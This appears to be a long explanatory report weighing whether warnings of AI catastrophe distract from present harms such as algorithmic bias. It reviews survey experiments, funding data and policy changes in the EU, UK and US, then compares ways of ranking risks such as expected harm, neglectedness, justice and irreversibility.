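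Their evidence on how companies frame the debate is thin. They cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in February 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also cite OpenAI whistleblowers who complained to the US financial regulator that the company's agreements stopped staff from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted everyone to talk about catastrophe would be unlikely to silence employees who wanted to discuss it. But the Gemini case shows only that a company reacts when millions of people can see an embarrassing fault, and a job applicant wrongly rejected by a program can't create that kind of pressure.

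People who worry about catastrophe have a better reply on legislation, because governments have acted on present harms too. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as dangers from advanced models. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic harm from the largest models.

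Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger of a technology can increase attention to its other dangers. They concede that there may be some distraction, since measures such as cleaning training data may help with only one of the dangers.

The paper therefore shows that the argument lacks support, but not that it is false. If a critic dropped three of the four effects and kept only the one about legislators, the argument would still deserve an answer. Readers can check the paper's logic for themselves, so Risto Uuk's interest as an employee of the Future of Life Institute matters most in the choice of examples, which come mainly from 2023 and 2024.

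### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their 69 hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out only the results that suit a theory.

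The experiment randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause each of several possible outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows the main effects of the existential headlines. The values in the last column are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

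| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change in rating | P-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
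| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made participants more likely to believe that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

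One result suggests the opposite. In Study 2, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The corrected P-value of 0.051 narrowly misses the usual threshold, which isn't enough reason to ignore the result. A better reason for doubt is that the larger Study 3 did not replicate it. A calculation from Study 3's published figures gives a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely. However, the studies differed in participants and method. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement per category, while the Americans in Study 3 rated all of them.

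Participants also rated the impact of existential harms about the same as that of immediate ones. These ratings are a poor guide to how people weigh the two dangers against each other, because taken literally they would mean that human extinction matters about as much as misinformation. Probably the ten-point scale was too short to show how much worse people considered extinction, or extinction seemed too unreal to rate.

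A more important limit is that the experiments added headlines about extinction without removing any others, whereas a newspaper that gives its front page to extinction has less room for a report on biased hiring software. The experiments also measured opinions immediately after one short exposure, while the public has been reading such warnings for years. Finally, the participants were members of the public. A legislator may be just as worried about discrimination after a briefing on superintelligence and still spend the committee's limited time on superintelligence.

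The results do rule out a simple version of the argument, in which people who hear about extinction promptly stop caring about bias. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology* and is skeptical of doomsday forecasts, welcomed the paper and said he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguishes between distracting individuals and distracting the coalitions that influence policy, and thinks neither has happened.

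### When people have to choose

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made people choose between messages about AI instead of using a rating scale, which lets people express concern about everything at once. In October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

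Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction, which scored modestly. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. One unsuccessful message about an AI therapist accounts for much of the low score for mental health.

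This method measures only relative appeal, so a message about extinction could appeal to many people and still rank below one about their jobs. The researchers also did not test bias as a theme. Inequality is the closest theme they tested, and its weak result gives no reason to think that a campaign about biased hiring would get the attention that a campaign about extinction does not.

The lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and they say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children to build support for measures against AI's risks, including catastrophic ones. That strategy almost reverses the distraction argument, because people worried about catastrophe would draw attention to present harms. It could still neglect bias if campaigners chose only the harms that most voters care about.

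The public may never have given extinction much attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the well-known open letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI itself ranked below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

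They also point out that when voters don't give an issue priority, officials and interest groups have more say over policy. If so, the experiments on the public may have tested the wrong group for distraction.

### Searches and grants

In an early analysis from December 2023, Erich Grunewald looked elsewhere, examining policy, web searches, the social media followings of AI ethics advocates, and grants. He also drew a comparison with environmental campaigns. Swoboda and colleagues rely on his analysis for much of their evidence. Grunewald works on AI governance and acknowledged that he is closer to the people who worry about existential risk.

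Searches for most present harms and for the people who campaign against them held steady or grew after interest in existential risk surged in spring 2023. Grunewald then tried to separate the effect of that surge from that of general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure usually varies, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's organisation, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for copyright fell by about 0.3. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, a small but statistically significant drop, and searches for "algorithmic bias" showed no clear change.

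These estimates assume that nothing else drove interest in both subjects, which Grunewald admitted was not true. A single news story about a chatbot could lead people to look up both extinction and bias on the same day. This makes the estimates weak evidence against the claim that concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms, and the two declines are equally weak evidence for that claim.

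In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, the foundation gave the league $1.33 million for three years, almost four times as much per year. It also increased its support for Timnit Gebru's research institute. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work focused on AI's present harms. Funding did not suddenly collapse, although foundations take months to decide on grants and may have made some of these decisions before the surge.

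Later sums are larger but hard to compare. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced a five-year, $500 million programme called Humanity AI. It covers democracy, education, work, culture and security, so only part of the money could go to fairness. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a leading funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, said in early 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on one call for technical safety research. That figure excludes its other AI grants, and neither figure includes what AI companies spend on their own safety and fairness staff. A project such as a study of how to audit a model could also count towards both causes.

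Even exact totals would not show that concern about catastrophe takes money from present harms, because they wouldn't show where the money would otherwise have gone. Open Philanthropy also funds global health and farm animal welfare. If its staff had never worried about AI catastrophe, the money would probably have gone to those causes rather than to campaigns against biased hiring. A real trade-off is more likely when a university has one vacant post in AI policy and must choose between a candidate who studies catastrophe and one who studies present harms, but nobody has counted such choices.

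### How much has catastrophe talk changed policy?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study technology and society, argue that talk of catastrophe already shapes policy. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent advocate of work on existential risk, later chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Center for AI Safety, which published the statement on extinction, also helped draft SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed.

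These examples show that concern about catastrophe has influenced policy, but not that it has taken attention or resources from present harms. Bengio's group wrote rules for the most capable models, and nothing suggests that his appointment took staff from officials who deal with discrimination. SB 1047, a bill about catastrophe, failed partly because of a version of the distraction argument. Newsom said it could burden the state's AI companies, and also that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive.

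Bareis and colleagues also say that ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped put existential risk at the centre of American policy. This is hard to accept, since Andreessen has ridiculed warnings about existential risk and campaigned against regulation based on them. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold, poorly supported claims. That bears on whether the danger is plausible, but it doesn't measure what governments stopped doing because of concern about it.

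If talk of catastrophe were displacing work on fairness, rules to prevent catastrophe should grow while rules against discrimination shrink, partly because of that talk. Four recent changes allow a rough check.

| Change | Rules or work on discrimination | Rules or work on catastrophe | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2026 | Postponed | Main duties kept | Cost, late standards and industry pressure |
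| UK institute, 2025 | Dropped from its remit | Kept, with more emphasis on security | Government priorities, with concern about catastrophe a partial cause |
| US federal government, from 2025 | Cut back | Partly withdrawn too | Party politics |
| California, 2025 | Strengthened | Strengthened | Separate campaigns that could both succeed |

#### The European Union

The duties in the EU's AI Act most relevant to bias cover "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit and policing. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The main duties on developers of general-purpose models, including duties meant to prevent catastrophes, have applied since August 2025.

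Europe acted on catastrophic risk and postponed its rules on discrimination. That timing fits the distraction argument well, but the reasons for the delay do not. The Commission wanted to reduce costs for businesses, and the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. Europe's standards bodies were responsible for those standards, and different people wrote the code of practice for general-purpose models. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause, citing competitiveness.

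#### The United Kingdom

Britain is the best case for the distraction argument. The government created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it held a summit on the dangers of advanced AI. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle bias, but the new institute's plans did include tests for biased outputs.

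The UK government created the AI Safety Institute largely out of concern about catastrophe. In February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech or on bias, a present harm that had been part of its work. The institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

That concern probably made the choice easier, but it doesn't explain the timing. The government was equally worried about catastrophe in 2023, when it included bias in the plans. By 2025 a new government wanted economic growth and good relations with Washington, where Vance and others were attacking AI rules as excessive and ideological. Days before the name change, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The government had shifted its focus from fairness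 to security rather than from present harms to future ones, since the new remit also covers fraud and child sexual abuse.

The British equality and data protection regulators kept their powers over biased systems, but work on fairness lost a team with technical skill and early access to the newest models, which those regulators can't easily replace. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* similarly left bias to other assessments. This division of labour is sensible only if somebody does the work the specialists hand over.

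#### The United States

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. This ended both its instructions to federal agencies about discrimination by AI and its requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. If concern about catastrophe had displaced concern about fairness, the reporting requirement should have survived.

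In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact, the legal theory behind the case against Workday. The order can't stop a private lawsuit like Derek Mobley's, but it makes a federal investigation of similar software less likely. In July the administration's AI Action Plan called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guidance on managing AI risk. In December Trump issued another order, attacking state regulation of AI and singling out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination.

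These orders oppose anti-discrimination work on principle, so the influence of people who fear superintelligence isn't needed to explain them. Some of those people make the opposite complaint, that officials now distrust the word "safety" because they associate it with campaigns about bias. Work on catastrophic risks did fare somewhat better than work on bias, since the Action Plan still called for tests of whether advanced models endanger national security. As in Britain, a danger was more likely to keep official support if the government could describe it as a security matter.

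#### The states

California addressed both present and catastrophic harms in autumn 2025. Rules that took effect on October 1 clarified that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated hiring systems. Two days earlier, Governor Newsom had signed SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. New York has also passed a law on advanced models, the RAISE Act.

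A civil rights agency wrote California's employment rules, while the legislature passed SB 53, so the two measures barely competed for the same people's time. A small state with one technology committee might have to choose between them. But companies that want fewer rules oppose both kinds. Trippenbach and colleagues describe several new political funds in the United States that intend to help elect legislators who would avoid regulating AI. A legislator who owes a seat to such a fund is unlikely to vote for either kind of rule.

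## How can such different harms be ranked?

A foundation that pays for an audit of hiring software can't spend the same money on testing whether AI agents obey instructions. To choose between such projects, it needs a way to compare a lost job with a small chance of extinction. People use several criteria that produce different rankings, so two people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about which harm should come first.

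### Expected harm and a low bar

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts the same as a thousand certain deaths. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks this way and divide their efforts in proportion. Extinction would be so large a loss that this measure tends to favour work on loss of control, even for people who think losing control is improbable. Autonomous weapons also rank high if swarms of them could kill on the scale that Stuart Russell described.

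Huw Price, the philosopher who co-wrote a reply to Nature's 2023 editorial, concludes from this in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The paper's 2023 preprint lists him as a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, a supplier, had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. Under pressure from NASA, Thiokol's managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

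Price also argues that the two sides of the AI debate don't carry an equal burden of proof. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so dangerous, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. If wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would be far worse than wrongly worrying about it, people who dismiss the risk need the stronger case. This is a good reason to keep investigating loss of control, but it doesn't determine how much to spend, because false alarms also do harm. An emergency department has to limit them once they fill beds that other patients need.

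Price suggests using the risk of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Andrew Ng put the chance of extinction by an AI takeover within a century at no more than one in ten million. Ng meant this as a reason not to worry, yet a risk of that size would be barely acceptable by Price's standard. The comparison is loose because one figure is per flight and the other per century.

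The limit on acceptable risk can also become absurdly low. Suppose a risk of one in 10 million is acceptable for a flight carrying 200 people, and the limit shrinks in proportion to the number of lives at stake. For eight billion people, the limit would be one in 400 trillion, and nobody could show that any new technology was that safe.

Philosophers call a related problem *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you a vast reward tomorrow. He can always name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, however little you trust him. In the same way, a big enough imagined disaster could outrank every real one.

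Price calls this objection reasonable but denies that it applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". He also thinks rough estimates can be good enough to act on. The Challenger engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and when doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to use the estimates they have. These are fair replies about the size of the risk, but someone deciding how to spend money also needs to know the chance that the money will prevent the disaster, which can be tiny even if the disaster is fairly likely.

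### What the next unit of effort buys

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and work do the most good, often uses three factors to compare problems. *Scale* is how much harm a problem does. *Tractability* is how much of it a given amount of extra effort would remove, and *neglectedness* is how little effort it receives relative to its size. A common version multiplies them:

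Good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The last term measures neglectedness. A million dollars adds 10 percent to a field that has $10 million, but only 1 percent to one that has $100 million. The formula estimates the value of the next dollar, so a grant to work on an enormous problem can do little good if other donors already fund everything useful. Dividing effort in proportion to expected harm, as ISO 31000 advises, can fail to account for this.

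The following example uses invented numbers. A life-year is a year of healthy life, so 0.01 life-year is a little under four days.

| | Present harm | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 1 million a year | 8 billion |
| Loss per person | 0.01 life-year | 30 life-years |
| Chance of it happening in the decade | Certain | 0.1% |
| Expected loss over the decade | 100,000 life-years | 240 million life-years |

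The expected harm from the catastrophe is 2,400 times as large as the present harm. Suppose a programme against the present harm removes 10 percent of it, saving 10,000 life-years. The same money would save as many expected life-years if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about one part in 24,000. If it would cut the chance by less than that, the present harm should come first, and if by more, the catastrophe should. For example, a cut of one part in a million would save only 240 expected life-years, while a cut of one part in ten thousand would save 24,000.

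Nobody can measure tractability that precisely. A cut of one part in 24,000 would lower the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 percent to about 0.099996 percent, a difference no experiment could detect. The wording of a claim can also change the ranking. A grant applicant's promise to reduce the risk "by one in a million" could mean cutting the existing risk by a millionth, as in the example, or lowering the probability itself by one in a million. The second reduction would be a thousand times larger and would save 240,000 life-years.

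An estimate of what a worldwide effort could achieve offers a rough guide. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts, who on average put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5 percent. They expected "pragmatic" measures by governments and organisations to lower this to 12 percent, or by almost half. Suppose such measures halved the risk and cost $120 billion, another invented figure. If every dollar achieved the same reduction, $10 million would cut the risk by one part in 24,000, exactly the reduction needed for a tie. But one research team might find a flaw that everyone else had missed, while another might make AI systems more useful and tempt companies to release them sooner, which could increase the risk and make tractability negative.

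The result also depends on the assumed 0.1 percent chance. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, gave estimates from 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. The next table applies the example to two people's very different estimates for a century, each spread evenly over ten decades.

| Chance of catastrophe in the decade | Expected loss in life-years | Cut in the chance needed for a tie |
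|---|---|---|
| One in 100 million, from Ng's upper limit | 2,400 | Impossible |
| 0.1%, as in the example | 240 million | One part in 24,000 |
| 1%, from Toby Ord's estimate | 2.4 billion | One part in 240,000 |

If Ng is right, the programme against the present harm ranks higher however tractable the catastrophe is, because removing the whole risk would save only 2,400 life-years. Anyone who accepts a probability near the other two has to judge how tractable the catastrophe is.

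The figures for the present harm would also be hard to establish. If each person lost 0.05 life-years to a biased decision rather than 0.01, the same programme would save 50,000 life-years, and the tie would move to one part in 4,800. Researchers can check part of this calculation, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they measured the effect of correcting a hospital program, but nobody can run a comparable test on the chance of extinction.

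There is little good evidence on how neglected each danger is, because few companies publish what they spend on each one. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined which of 24 AI risks large companies acknowledge in public documents. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the world's 100 largest listed companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment. Across all 100 companies, the figures were 41 and two. How often companies acknowledged a risk did not correlate with how severe experts thought it was.

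This suggests that misalignment is the more neglected of the two, but a company may mention discrimination because it fears lawsuits and then do little to reduce it. The sample also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have published a good deal about misalignment. Only 4 percent of the 100 companies acknowledged "unequal performance across groups", a separate category that includes AI systems that are less accurate for some groups. By that measure, part of the bias problem is nearly as neglected as misalignment.

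### Known victims and known causes

People who distrust such calculations may prefer to act first on harms whose victims and causes are clear. This criterion favours work on biased decisions and, since the strike on the school in Minab, on targeting support systems. Autonomous weapons rank lower because it isn't certain that one has ever chosen and killed a person on its own, and a permanent loss of control comes last.

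People working on known harms can also learn from their mistakes more easily. A team that corrects a hospital program can compare results before and after, and abandon a method that fails. But people trying to prevent extinction may never find out whether their work helped, since humanity may well survive the decade without it.

But this criterion can direct effort to whatever is easiest to document, such as wrongful arrests rather than biased rejections by hiring software, even if the rejections are far more common. It also depends on people getting a second chance, which they wouldn't have after extinction.

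Those responsible for a harm have a duty to address it, whichever danger ranks first. A bank that runs a discriminatory lending program owes its rejected applicants a correction, and donating to research on loss of control wouldn't excuse it. Likewise, a company whose AI agents break into other organisations' computers has to stop them, however many life-years it might save elsewhere. Rankings matter more to people who are free to choose a problem, such as donors, researchers and, to some extent, legislators.

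People can know who was harmed and still disagree about who is responsible. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey generally assigned the most responsibility to governments, regulators and developers of general-purpose AI, and saw users and the public as most vulnerable. One expert disagreed in the case of discrimination, comparing general-purpose AI to a knife, whose maker is less to blame for a stabbing than the attacker. Another pointed out that many developers simply switch on their cloud provider's bias detection and trust it, which gives the provider a large share of the responsibility.

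### A wrong as well as a loss

Counting lost life-years doesn't account for how people lost them. Suppose two employers each use software that mistakenly rejects 1,000 qualified applicants. One program's errors are random, while the other's all affect applicants from a single ethnic group. The applicants lose the same amount of work in both cases, but the second employer has also discriminated against them.

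The criterion of justice gives priority to people whom institutions have already wronged, even if helping others would save more life-years. A related view, prioritarianism, gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. Both tend to favour work on bias, because bias often adds to disadvantages a group already suffers.

One way to account for justice is to give extra weight to life-years lost through discrimination. If the money could save 24,000 life-years by reducing the chance of catastrophe, a weight of 2.4 would make the programme against the present harm equally valuable. If it could save 240,000, the weight would have to be 24, which fewer people would accept. Others would reject any such weight because they think a state owes each citizen equal treatment and may not trade it away, even to improve everyone's chance of survival.

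Justice can also be a reason to prioritise harms other than bias. A company that builds a dangerous AI system imposes a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it and may gain little from it. That is arguably a wrong even if no disaster happens. The families of the children killed in Minab also have at least as strong a claim to justice as a job applicant rejected by a biased algorithm.

### Harm that cannot be undone

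Many people give extra weight to permanent harm because a reversible mistake leaves time to notice and correct it. This favours work on extinction and on the "strict" loss of control that Stix and colleagues describe. It may also favour early action on autonomous weapons, since governments will find it harder to give them up once their rivals have them.

Present harms can be permanent too. Compensation from the Dutch state can't give the parents it accused of fraud back the years they spent in debt. Price quotes two researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who point out that today's decisions about a technology can limit people's later choices. If a government rebuilt its welfare system around one scoring program and dismissed the staff who once made the decisions, removing the program would become much harder.

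Counting people who don't exist yet changes the comparison most. The worked example counted only the eight billion people alive today. If extinction also prevented 100 billion future lives of 70 years each, another invented figure, the expected loss would rise from 240 million to about 7.2 billion life-years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one part in about 720,000 would then save as many expected life-years as the programme against the present harm. Longtermists, who hold that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, often argue this way.

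Some philosophers deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. Thorstad lists several of their reasons, including that adding good lives that would otherwise never have existed doesn't make the world better, and that our descendants might suffer. But someone who gives no weight to future people can still give priority to preventing catastrophe, because the original 240 million life-years all belong to people now alive.

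### Does anyone have to choose?

Some people think there is little real need to rank these dangers. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) complain of a "false appearance of scarcity" and deny that AI safety is an either-or issue. They argue that work on safe machines could also solve many of the problems that sceptics put first. Price likewise asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, though he accepts that money and time are limited.

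A society can fund several efforts, and the worked example gives a reason to do so. Suppose the first grant against the present harm saves 10,000 life-years, but a second saves only 4,000 because the first has paid for the easiest work. If a grant against catastrophe saves 6,000, a donor with two grants should give one to each cause. So ranking a danger first doesn't justify giving it all the money. Splitting the money also limits the harm done if an estimate of tractability is badly wrong.

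The hope that safety work will also solve the other problems is less convincing, since some safety measures do nothing about bias. Even if society as a whole doesn't have to choose which harms to work on, a researcher has only one career and a small regulator may be able to afford only one technical team, so they still do.

Thorstad points out that doubts about AI catastrophe may make work on problems outside AI, including poverty, global health and climate change, relatively more attractive. A donor who came to share Ng's view of the risk might therefore pay for vaccines rather than audits of hiring software.

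### How experts and the public rank the dangers

Saeri and colleagues' experts came from 37 countries and answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round they saw the group's anonymous answers and could revise their own, a procedure called the Delphi method. They assessed 24 risks over five years, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of severity from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These risks had the highest average severity if nobody took additional measures:

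| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to neglect safety | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Discrimination is not among them. It also missed the top five when each expert chose up to three main concerns from the full list. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 27 percent, followed by concentration of power, at 24 percent. No risk came close to a majority, so the experts disagreed widely about priorities.

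The survey doesn't rank the three dangers in this debate separately. "Weapons and cyberattacks" combines autonomous weapons with malware and biological weapons. "Dangerous capabilities" includes harm from both misaligned systems and people who misuse AI. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, says in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that competition is partly a cause of the other risks. The same harm can therefore count twice.

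The severity scale also hides huge differences. One expert gave AI discrimination a 70 percent chance of substantial harm (level 3) and a 30 percent chance of severe harm (level 4), for an average of 3.3. That is barely below the leading risks, although level 5 covers everything from a million deaths to extinction, so an average on this scale doesn't measure expected harm. The scale also put very different losses at the same level, such as "apartheid-like conditions" and the deaths of up to a million people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equivalent.

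The estimates of catastrophe are probably too high. The experts gave each of the 24 risks, including discrimination and toxic content, at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe even with cost-effective measures in place. They rated severity only for risks in their own fields, and some had volunteered for the survey. Saeri and colleagues warn that such specialists tend to expect extreme outcomes more often than people with strong forecasting records do. The survey also didn't cover which measures would work, so it can't show where more spending would do the most good.

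The public's order is different. When 330 Americans described their fears about AI for *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), lost jobs came up 144 times, uncontrollable AI 49 times and bias 26 times. These counts show which fears came to mind, not what people would pay to prevent. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, cites a 2023 survey in which people worldwide worried most about cybersecurity and generally less about bias. Another study, cited in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), found that American voters thought society-wide risks from AI were more likely and more damaging than AI experts did.

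The wording of a question can change the apparent ranking. In a July 2023 poll, 70 percent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. People can agree with such a statement without giving up any other priority. Existential risk proved much less persuasive when Trippenbach and colleagues made Americans choose between messages about AI.
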